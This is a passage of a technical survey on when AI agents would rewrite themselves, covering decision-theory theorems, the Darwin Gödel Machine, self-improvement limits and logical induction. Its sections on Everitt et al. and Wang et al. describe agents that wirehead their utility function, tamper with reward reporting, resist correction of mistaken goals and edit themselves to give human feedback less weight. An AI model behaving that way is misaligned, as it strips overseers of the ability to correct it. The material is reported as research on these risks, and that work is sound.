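A UDT 1.0 agent sometimes has a good reason to edit itself. In the button game with $g$ = 0.2, pressing green is worth $2, pressing red is worth $4, and wiring itself is worth $10. The agent would therefore wire itself, and so behave as a UDT 1.1 agent would have from the start.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called policy coordination. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy the agent actually follows. If some policy $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi_0$ overall, then each response in $\pi$, considered singly, must look at least as good as the agent's actual response:

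$$E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi) \ge E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_0) \;\Rightarrow\; E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi(o)) \ge E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi_0(o)) \text{ for all } o$$

The button game with $g$ = 0.2 violates this. Two greens are worth more than two reds, but each green looks worse than a red when considered on its own.

Given policy fairness and policy coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an edit to every ordinary action. Suppose it did, on seeing some $o$. Its policy $\pi_0$ would then contain an edit at $o$. By policy fairness, $\text{eff}(\pi_0)$ is as good as $\pi_0$. By policy coordination, the response to $o$ in $\text{eff}(\pi_0)$ looks at least as good as the edit. That response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the assumption that the agent strictly prefers the edit to every ordinary action.

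Policy coordination is the weak point because it comes close to assuming the result. Demski and colleagues call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The agent doesn't reach this belief by considering how it makes decisions. An agent caught in the button game's trap uses exactly the same rule as one that isn't, and Theorem 2 gives no reason why either should expect to avoid the trap.

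### Reasoning about one's own rule

Theorem 3 replaces policy coordination with assumptions about what the agent believes about its own rule. Take an edit $m$ that is available on seeing $o$ and forces the response $\bar a$ to another observation $\bar o$. Write $Q(a, b)$ for the expected utility of doing $a$ on seeing $o$ and $b$ on seeing $\bar o$, judged from the prior:

$$Q(a, b) = E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a \wedge \pi^*(\bar o) = b\big)$$

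Here $b$ can be a particular action or a description of one. "Dial 471" and "dial the combination that opens the safe" may pick out the same action, but someone who doesn't know the combination will value them very differently. The proof uses two descriptions of the response to $\bar o$:

$$J = \arg\max_{b} \max_{a} Q(a, b) \qquad\qquad S = \arg\max_{b} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(\bar o) = b)$$

$J$ is the response that belongs to the best joint pair of actions, and $S$ is the response that looks best singly, which is the one UDT 1.0 returns. Throughout, $a$ ranges over ordinary actions on seeing $o$, and $b$ over all responses to $\bar o$. The proof is then a chain from the value of the edit to the value of the best ordinary action:

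$$\begin{aligned}
E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = m) &= Q(\hat m, \bar a) && \text{fine-grained fairness} \\
&\le \max_a Q(a, \bar a) && \hat m \text{ is an ordinary action} \\
&\le \max_b \max_a Q(a, b) && \bar a \text{ is one possible response} \\
&\le \max_a Q(a, J) && \text{faith in joint argmax} \\
&= \max_a Q(a, S) && \text{action coordination} \\
&= \max_a E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a) && \text{knowledge of decision procedure}
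\end{aligned}$$

The edit is therefore never strictly better than the best ordinary action. Besides the assumptions named on the right, the proof relies on limited self-modification, so that a single forced response describes the edit.

All five assumptions hold in the button game if the agent is sure it will press green on the second try. Pressing green on the first try is then worth $10, the same as wiring. Small changes to the game can make any one of the assumptions false and give the agent a reason to edit itself.

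*Limited self-modification* requires an edit made on one observation to force the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't itself be an edit.

Suppose the game is extended to three tries, with $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing for a mixture. The agent assumes that its other two presses will be red. Forcing one of them to be green gains nothing, because the other is still red. An edit that forces both to be green is worth $10, while the best ordinary press is worth $5. The agent's choices are well coordinated two at a time, because with the third press red, the best pair is two reds. Red is also what the agent would choose for a single press. It can do better only if all three presses change together.

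Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax this restriction a good deal, but they doubt it will disappear for agents that learn from experience, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent edit to itself.

*Fine-grained fairness* requires that making an edit be worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent would have produced the forced response anyway. This condition concerns only the two responses involved, whereas policy fairness compares whole policies.

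An updateless agent does have a reason to rewrite itself if a technician inspects the machine after the game and pays $1 for real rewiring. Rewiring is then worth $11, while pretending to rewire and then pressing green unaided is worth $10.

*Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent must expect at least as much from "whichever response belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair it could name. This does not follow just from the best response being best by definition, because the agent has to value the description without necessarily knowing which response it picks out.

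Suppose that on its first try the agent assigns a 10% probability to its calculation of the best pair coming out as red, and is sure that it will act on the result. Pressing green now is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and rewiring itself is worth $10, so the agent would pay up to $1 to rewire itself.

Doubting such an easy sum would be silly, but doubt is reasonable in harder problems. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent can be unsure what its later actions will be but not how good they will be. It can still overestimate their value. A chess program that wrongly expected its later calculation to find a brilliant move would satisfy the assumption and decline to edit itself, even if the edit would help.

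Small failures of this assumption at least do only small damage. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows, if the agent's faith falls short by at most ε, it can't prefer an edit by more than ε. In the example, both amounts are $1. (Whether a reasoner with limited computing power could make ε shrink over time is a further problem.)

*Action coordination* requires the agent to be certain that $S$, the response that looks best on its own, is the same as $J$, the response that belongs to the best pair.

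The original button game with $g$ = 0.2 is the standard failure. The agent can be quite sure that the best pair is two greens, but it also thinks its rule will probably return red on the other try. The best ordinary press is worth $4 and wiring is worth $10. The agent expects to do its sums correctly and still press the wrong button, because its rule evaluates each press separately. In a failure of faith in joint argmax, by contrast, the agent worries about making a mistake in its sums.

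Policy coordination also excluded this trap, by requiring every response in every equally good policy to look good. Action coordination is a weaker assumption, since it requires only that two calculations agree about one response. But the agent still has to be certain that they agree, and the theorem doesn't explain how that could come about.

*Knowledge of decision procedure.* The agent must be certain that it will give the response UDT 1.0 returns for each observation, but it doesn't have to know what that response is.

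Suppose the agent is sure that its rule will return green on the second try but thinks there is a 10% chance that a faulty circuit will make it press red. Pressing green now is worth $9, and wiring, which is certain to work, is worth $10, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

Updating agents also fail this condition, which is why an EDT agent would pay to bind itself before a counterfactual mugging. A UDT 1.0 agent already expects to pay on heads, so an edit that forced it to pay would gain it nothing.

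### What the third theorem improves

The agent in Theorem 3 can approve a choice without foreseeing it, because it knows how it will make the choice. Neither of the earlier theorems uses this kind of reasoning.

To reason this way, the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, since $J$ and $S$ are defined by expected utilities. Paul Christiano and others devised a framework in 2013 in which a probability distribution can describe itself without contradiction, but no real computer could do the calculations. The theorem therefore describes an ideal reasoner, though one that doesn't need complete foresight.

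In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of the theorem with a cruder form of action coordination. This form requires that learning how the agent responds in one situation never changes which response is best in another. The fruit grower deciding whether to cover her trees meets this condition, because what she would do without a frost warning makes no difference to what she should do after one.

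No agent can meet the cruder condition in the button game, however confident it is, because the best color to press is whichever matches the other press. The version in the main text allows the best response to depend on the agent's other responses, provided that the agent expects its choices to form the right combination. It therefore covers cases in which the agent has to cooperate with its later self, which the cruder condition leaves out.

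### Edits that make no difference

All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to edit itself. It may still be indifferent, as the satisficer was, so the theorems establish reflective consistency but not reflective stability.

Ties of this kind are common. Fine-grained fairness implies that an edit that forces a response is worth as much as pretending to make the edit, given that the agent would respond that way anyway. So if the agent is sure what its response will be, it is indifferent between hard-wiring that response and only pretending to. In the button game, an agent that is sure it will press green on both tries has no reason for or against hard-wiring itself to do so.

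The agent estimates that one such edit does no harm. But afterwards its response no longer comes from UDT 1.0, so knowledge of decision procedure fails at that point, and Theorem 3 doesn't cover the edited agent. An agent that broke ties at random could gradually replace its rule with a list of fixed answers. If the agent had been sure of a wrong answer, the edit would also make the mistake permanent, whereas the rule might have returned the right answer when the time came.

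A small cost of editing would remove the indifference. The proof of Theorem 3 needs only half of fine-grained fairness: an edit must not be worth more than the pretence, but it may be worth less. If every edit costs at least $c$ more than pretending to make it, the chain begins with

$$E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = m) \le Q(\hat m, \bar a) - c$$

and the best ordinary action comes out ahead by at least $c$. The agent then strictly prefers to keep its rule, which makes it reflectively stable with respect to those edits. If its faith in joint argmax falls short by ε, the cost has to be greater than ε. With the 10% doubt about the best pair, rewiring would have to cost more than $1.

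Costs can also favour editing, as in the electricity bill example. If a fixed answer is even slightly cheaper than a calculated one, an agent that is sure of its answer will strictly prefer to fix it. The balance between these costs depends on how the agent is built, so it can't be derived from a theorem that treats the agent only as a table of responses.

### When any action might disrupt the agent

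The three theorems divide actions into edits, which are certain to change the agent's later responses, and ordinary actions, which don't change its rule. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this division and instead assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement on the earlier work.

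It describes a physical agent better than the earlier model does. A robot that wades through a flooded room may get water in its processor, even though it isn't trying to edit itself. Deliberate edits are also less reliable than in the earlier model, because a soldering iron can slip.

An agent doesn't need perfect confidence in its later choices to leave them alone, as long as the available edits are less reliable than it is. Suppose that wiring in the button game succeeds 95% of the time, and that if wiring fails, the agent presses red on the second try. Wiring is then worth 0.95 × $10 = $9.50. An agent that thinks it has a 90% chance of pressing green unaided expects $9 from leaving itself alone, so it still prefers to wire itself. If that chance is 97%, leaving itself alone is worth $9.70, so it keeps its rule.

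According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling trust between agents that update on what they observe. The proof of Theorem 3 doesn't directly apply to such agents, because it uses the same prior to judge the edit and the later response, whereas an updating agent judges each with the probabilities it has at the time.

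## Self-modification by agents that only approximate the best choice

The theorems about updateless agents assume that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent with limited computing power will sometimes pick a slightly worse one. If it is choosing its successor, that successor may make an even worse choice. Whether these errors stay small depends on what kind of errors they are.

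### Three ways to value an edit

Even an agent that optimises perfectly can ruin itself if it optimises the wrong quantity. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy it will use at the next step. It may also choose its next goals, and it then follows the policy that serves those goals best.

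Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a constant factor γ for each step of delay. A utility of 1 at every step would add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the goals it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals, but assumes that it will keep its present policy whatever edit it makes.
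- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goals, and expects to follow whichever policy the edit installs.

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to and including step $t$, let $u_t$ be the agent's goals at step $t$, and let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the policy it selects for the next step. The three agents value an action $a_t$ as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(a_t) = E\big[\,u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\,\big] \\
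\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q(a_t) = E\big[\,u_t(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\,\big] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(a_t) = E\big[\,u_t(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_t)\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of all later steps, which each agent calculates by its own rule. The ignorant and realistic agents keep using $u_t$ throughout that calculation.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 a step. After the edit, the agent would have no reason to play well, and its moves would earn only 0.1 a step under its original utility function.

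| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of making the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit and may afterwards care only about stopping anyone from reversing it. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it could make this edit or any other by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because its later self would play badly.

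### What the realistic agent's guarantee requires

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy acts as well by the original goals as the first would have. Suppose the agent were about to install a policy that would act badly after some observation. Keeping the first policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other, so installing the bad policy wouldn't be optimal. The same argument applies at each later step. The proof requires the agent to give every possible observation some probability, because a policy could act badly after an observation with zero probability and still be optimal.

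This partly answers the worry that an indifferent agent might drift. A realistic agent can break ties in any way and may end up with different code, but its successors still act optimally in the situations they reach. Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy never edits itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

The theorem also assumes that edits have no direct effect on utility or on what the agent observes. This excludes predictors who read the agent's code, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier result that a CDT agent would rewrite itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor.

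An agent that acts well by its original goals may still not do what its designers want. If they made a mistake in the goals, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. If they meant the agent to learn its goals gradually, it may prefer a successor that stops learning and keeps its current goals. The agent may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. A chess agent that wants a high reported reward could tamper with the program that reports the reward without changing its own goals.

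### One flaw at a time

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives the realistic agent one of four flaws.

- *Imperfect choice*: at the start, its expected utility is up to ε below the best possible.
- *Wrong goals*: the utility it assigns to any step is off by up to ε.
- *Wrong world model*: the probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is off by up to ε.
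- *Wrong discount factor*: it uses γ where the correct factor is a larger number γ*, so it is too impatient.

They then bound how much expected utility the agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They don't discount this loss for the $t - 1$ steps that have already passed. The table gives the bounds, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in each case. In the last row, $k$ is the number of steps over which the agent's discounting halves the weight of a utility, about 6.6 here.

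| Flaw | Most the agent can lose from step $t$ | With an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong goals | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.20 |
| Wrong world model | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Wrong discount factor (0.90, should be 0.91) | about $\dfrac{2\gamma^{*k}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$ | 0.84 |

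Only the bound for imperfect choice depends on the time step $t$. An agent that chooses perfectly never installs a successor that is worse by its own estimate. If that estimate is slightly wrong, every later version optimises the same estimate, so the loss is no greater at step 1,000 than at step 1.

If each step's utility is off by at most ε, the discounted total for any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate the policy it picks by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound for wrong goals. With a wrong world model, errors build up over a long forecast, but discounting makes the distant part matter less.

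A bounded loss can still be very large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose full utility for seven steps and none afterwards over no utility for seven steps and full utility forever afterwards. If the correct factor is 0.99, the agent has chosen a discounted total of 7 over one of 93.

Imperfect choice is different because the agent's error is limited only in the total value measured from the first step. With discount factor $\gamma$, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ lowers that total by $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that may fall short by $\varepsilon$ at the start can therefore fall short by $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$, and this grows exponentially until it reaches the largest possible loss.

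### How bad the worst case is

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. At each step it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0. It has a numbered series of policies, each of which installs the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, policies 1 to 66 take the good action and all later ones take the bad action.

| Step | Loss from this step on | Bound |
|---|---|---|
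| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

The agent starts within 0.01 of the best possible total, but at step 67 it has lost everything that was still available. Making its choices ten times more accurate would only delay the collapse to step 89. Making it more patient helps more. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε of 0.01, the collapse comes at step 918.

If the agent's designers really do discount the future this steeply, they have lost less than 0.01, which matters little to them. Tětek and colleagues are worried about the case where designers care about the long run and discount it only to make the calculations manageable.

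The example's timing is contrived, because the agent has to behave perfectly for 66 steps and then fail completely, so that all of its errors come when discounting gives them little weight. The definition of imperfect choice allows this pattern but doesn't favour it. A program that couldn't edit itself could also behave this way if it contained a timer. Editing makes it possible for a good program to be replaced by a bad one. If the agent had kept its original policy, it would have stayed within 0.01 of the best at every step, and reinstalling that policy at step 67 would start another 66 good steps.

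Suppose instead that the agent's mistakes are random, and each step has the same small chance of an edit that permanently breaks it. An overall loss of 0.01 at the start then corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 9,000 per step. The chance that the agent has broken is only 0.7% by step 67, and it takes more than 6,000 steps to reach one half. The decline is far slower than in the worst case, but the eventual result is the same because nothing repairs the agent.

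For two of the other flaws, random errors can do damage of the same order as the worst case. Tětek and colleagues describe environments in which the agent loses a quarter of the maximum to random errors in its goals, and at least a sixteenth to random errors in its world model. They prove no similar result for imperfect choice, and say not every such agent will do as badly as the bound allows.

The bound for imperfect choice is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the agent's behavior can get worse much sooner after a rare observation. If an observation has a 0.1% chance of coming first, a successor that acts badly forever after seeing it lowers the starting total by only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so the agent can install that successor immediately and stay within its allowance of 0.01.

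Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to edit itself, because its reasoning about when to be cautious could contain the same errors as the rest of its reasoning. Their model includes neither people who could correct the agent nor agents whose errors shrink as they learn.

### Accepting edits on test results

Some programs now rewrite themselves, relying on tests instead of the proofs that a Gödel machine would need. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that edits its own Python code, which controls how a fixed language model works on programming tasks. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the result and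 archives it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

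The archive lets the system recover from bad edits, which the model of Tětek and colleagues did not allow. Two edits in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent produced agents that scored below their parents, but later edits more than made up for the losses. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always edited its latest working version, a bad edit made later improvement harder. But the agents can't edit the archive or the procedure for picking parents, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they could.

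The method also assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. Several successors depart from this assumption or refine the search:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.
- Hyperagents makes the procedure for proposing edits editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).
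- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across many tasks and lines of descent, where earlier systems typically used one failed run.
- AIDE², from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), tests agents on AI research tasks directly.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. It also reports that a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. That system uses a newer language model than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so better self-editing can't be the only reason for its score.

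### Better scores and worse learning

A test measures how well an agent performs now, but an edit to the agent can also change how well it learns later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility–learning tension" between the two. An edit may raise the agent's utility on the evidence it has while making that evidence a poorer guide to new cases.

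Suppose an agent learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and each edit may raise the polynomial's degree by one. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labelling of $d + 1$ points. If the agent has 20 examples labelled by coin toss, it can keep raising the degree until, at degree 19, it classifies all 20 correctly. Its score on those examples rises from poor to perfect, but it will still be right only half the time on new ones.

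The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent has a general guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through edits it would accept has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee means that some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly best rule, whatever process produces the examples.

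Wang and colleagues prove that an agent will keep expanding its capacity without limit if its utility function directly rewards capacity and suitable edits are always available. Without such a reward, an agent that accepts capacity-increasing edits could still expand without limit unless something caps its capacity, but they don't prove that it will. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well when worst-case theory offers no useful guarantee. Their results therefore don't show that self-editing agents will usually lose the ability to learn, only that an agent free to keep expanding can't rely on a worst-case guarantee.

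One proposal allows an edit only if it keeps the agent within a limited-capacity family of rules that its designers fixed in advance and clearly reduces the error rate on a separate set of examples. Suppose the measured error rate is 30%, each measurement may be off by 3 percentage points, and the designers want a real improvement of at least 2 points. The new version must have a measured error rate of 22% or lower, because both measurements could be wrong in the edit's favour. If the true error rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has a rate of 10%, the agent can make at most ten such edits.

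The rule protects learning only while it stays in place. An agent that can edit the rule may have a reason to weaken it, and a second rule to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. Their guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the test examples, which is often false when an agent affects its surroundings.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the argument to human correction. It describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human feedback, and gradually edits itself to give the feedback less weight. The agent may perform its tasks as well as before, while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. A realistic agent would have a motive for such edits, since correction threatens its present goals. Wang, Dorchen and Jin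 argue that an agent could also become hard to correct without that motive, because edits that improved its task score also made it less sensitive to feedback. They support this with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have seen it in deployed systems.

### After a validated improvement

A harness is everything around a language model that makes it an agent, including its prompts, tools and code. An edit to the harness that fixes some failures can break things that used to work. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when the gains are sure to outweigh the losses.

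Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit lets it solve a quarter of those. This adds 10 percentage points to its overall success rate. Suppose also that its chance of success on the other 60% of tasks changes by 10 points on average. Even if all these changes are for the worse, they cost 6 points overall, so the edit gains at least 4. In general, if $Z$ is the failure rate, $L$ the overall gain from tasks the agent used to fail, and δ the average change on the rest, an edit is certain to help when

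$$L > (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

Cai and colleagues turn this into a test that allows for measurement error. If the agent applies the test at every step, then with high probability the guaranteed gains add up over the whole series of edits.

The test becomes useless as the agent gets better. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks and the test allows scores on the rest to change by an average of up to 10 points. The test assumes the largest allowed loss, which is 9.5 points averaged over all tasks, so an edit must gain more than that on the failed tasks. Those tasks can add at most 5 points, so the test rejects every edit, including harmless ones. Measuring each edit's actual losses lets the agent improve further, but the remaining improvements keep getting smaller. In the worst case, the number of test runs needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for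 improvement.

Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment on data-science programming tasks, in which agents produced 288 candidate edits. The target was a gain of at least 5 points from previously failed tasks, with an average change of no more than 50 points on the others. The original test accepted only two edits, but in later tests between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agents had generated them. Meeting this loose target didn't guarantee an overall improvement, but further runs confirmed that at least one rejected edit improved performance on the tasks used. Its measured gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but 48 test tasks were too few to rule out a gain as low as 3.8, which is below the 5-point target.

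A correctly validated improvement does not guarantee that later edits will help. Cai and colleagues prove this with an agent that has four equally common tasks and at first can do only one of them. Its first edit lets it do a second task, which raises its score from 25% to 50%, and the test confirms the gain. In one version of the example, the next edit raises the score to 75%, while in the other, no further edit changes anything. The two versions are identical up to and including the first edit, so no measurement made by then could distinguish them.

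The agent in this example stops improving but doesn't get worse, because the test would reject a harmful edit. The proof also allows the effects of a later edit to be completely unrelated to those of an earlier one. Edits to real software are probably more regular, so an agent's record may be some evidence of how much more it can improve. But that evidence depends on the regularity, which testing the first edit doesn't establish.

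## Trusting one's own future beliefs about mathematics

An agent that hasn't yet worked out which choice is best can't be certain how well it will choose once it has. To avoid interfering with its later self, it needs a reason to trust conclusions it hasn't reached. Many of these conclusions are mathematical, including those about what its own program will do, so it needs to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

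### Probabilities for facts one could calculate

Someone who hasn't looked up the 87,653rd digit of π might think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so the claim must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. Otherwise, its probability must be zero.

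Yet 10% seems a sensible answer. It expresses logical uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about an unseen coin toss because thinking harder can settle the digit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for probabilities that change as a reasoner thinks. They call a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor.

### A market in mathematical statements

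The standard treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$ the inductor sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs over time. Traders are programs that take the prices so far as input and compute what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some power of $n$.

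The theorems published by day $n$ rule out some ways of labelling statements true or false. A trader's holdings have a value under each labelling that remains. The trader exploits the market if these values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed amount. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. An inductor's price for any statement must therefore converge. Similarly, if the inductor kept charging 15 cents for claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, a trader could sell those shares and make an average of 5 cents on each. If no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance, the price must approach 10 cents.

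Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It combines all efficient traders into a single firm, with a budget for each, and looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm's total gain then never exceeds one dollar. Such prices exist because traders must respond gradually to price changes. This requirement also deals with statements such as "on day $n$, the price of this statement is below 50 cents", which would be true at 49 cents and false at 50. With one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents they will fall on.

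### Trusting later prices

If an inductor expected its price for a statement φ to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. So in the long run its current price matches the price it expects to set on any later day. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a reasoner can meet this condition and still distrust itself completely. It might give φ a probability of 50% while being sure that it will later work out the answer and believe the opposite of that answer.

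This matters for self-modification. Suppose an agent will calculate a certain digit of π and then, tomorrow, choose between 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if the digit is odd. Today it thinks odd and even are equally likely. If it trusts its later beliefs, it expects to take the bet when the digit is odd and the 60 cents otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.80. Fixing its choice today is worth at most $0.60, so it leaves the choice open. An agent that expects to believe the opposite of the truth would expect to bet only when the digit was even. Leaving the choice open would be worth only $0.30, so it would rather fix its choice now.

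Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust property that excludes this kind of distrust in the long run:

$$E_n\Big(1(\varphi_n)\cdot \text{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot E_n\Big(\text{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big)$$

Here $E_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, $f(n)$ is a later day, and $1(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if false. The function Ind rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$. An efficient program must be able to list the statements $\varphi_n$ and the widths $\delta_n$, while the thresholds $p_n$ may also depend on market prices. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

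Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it now gives the statement at least 95%. The threshold must be gradual because of statements such as "my price of this statement on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learned that the later price would be at least 50 cents, it should conclude that the statement is false, no matter how high that price is.

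This is a weaker form of the principle "if I can prove this, it is true", which Löb's theorem rules out for proof-based agents. It also barely constrains beliefs about improbable cases. If the inductor becomes sure that its later price won't exceed the threshold, both sides of the inequality approach zero, whatever it would believe if the price did exceed the threshold.

The property also doesn't guarantee anything on a particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day can't give a trader unlimited profit. Nor is there a general way to calculate when an inductor's prices will have settled. Suppose one could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then take any statement and search for a proof while checking whether its price is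 ever outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. An unprovable statement's price settles below $1, so it would eventually fail this check. This would give a general test for provability, which is impossible.

Even long-run accuracy depends on feedback. If the inductor learns whether each statement in a series is true before it prices the next, the average gap between its prices and the truth approaches zero. Without such feedback, the theorem guarantees only that this average repeatedly returns close to zero, and it could drift away in between.

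### Why an updateless agent needs more than this

Demski and colleagues require an updateless agent to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows which choice that is. In the example with the digit of π, the agent gets this knowledge by trusting its future beliefs. It doesn't know whether it will bet, but it expects its choice to be worth 80 cents, more than either option is worth today.

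The same reasoning works for any two options with values $X$ and $Y$ that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Let $w$ be the weight its later self will put on the first option, which is close to 1 if it then expects $X$ to be clearly greater and close to 0 if it expects $Y$ to be. A more general form of the self-trust theorem gives

$$E_n\big(wX + (1-w)Y\big) \;\approx_n\; E_n\big(w\,E_{f(n)}(X) + (1-w)\,E_{f(n)}(Y)\big)$$

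The later self puts most of the weight on whichever option it values more. The right side is therefore at least as large as today's estimate of either option, apart from a small loss when the two are nearly equal.

Applying this to UDT is harder, because the agent must judge each response by supposing that it makes that response. Its program returns only one answer, so every other supposition contradicts a mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that an inductor's beliefs about such suppositions are reasonable. The agent also has to judge its responses from a prior, and an inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. (Whether a later stage of belief should set the policy is a separate problem.)

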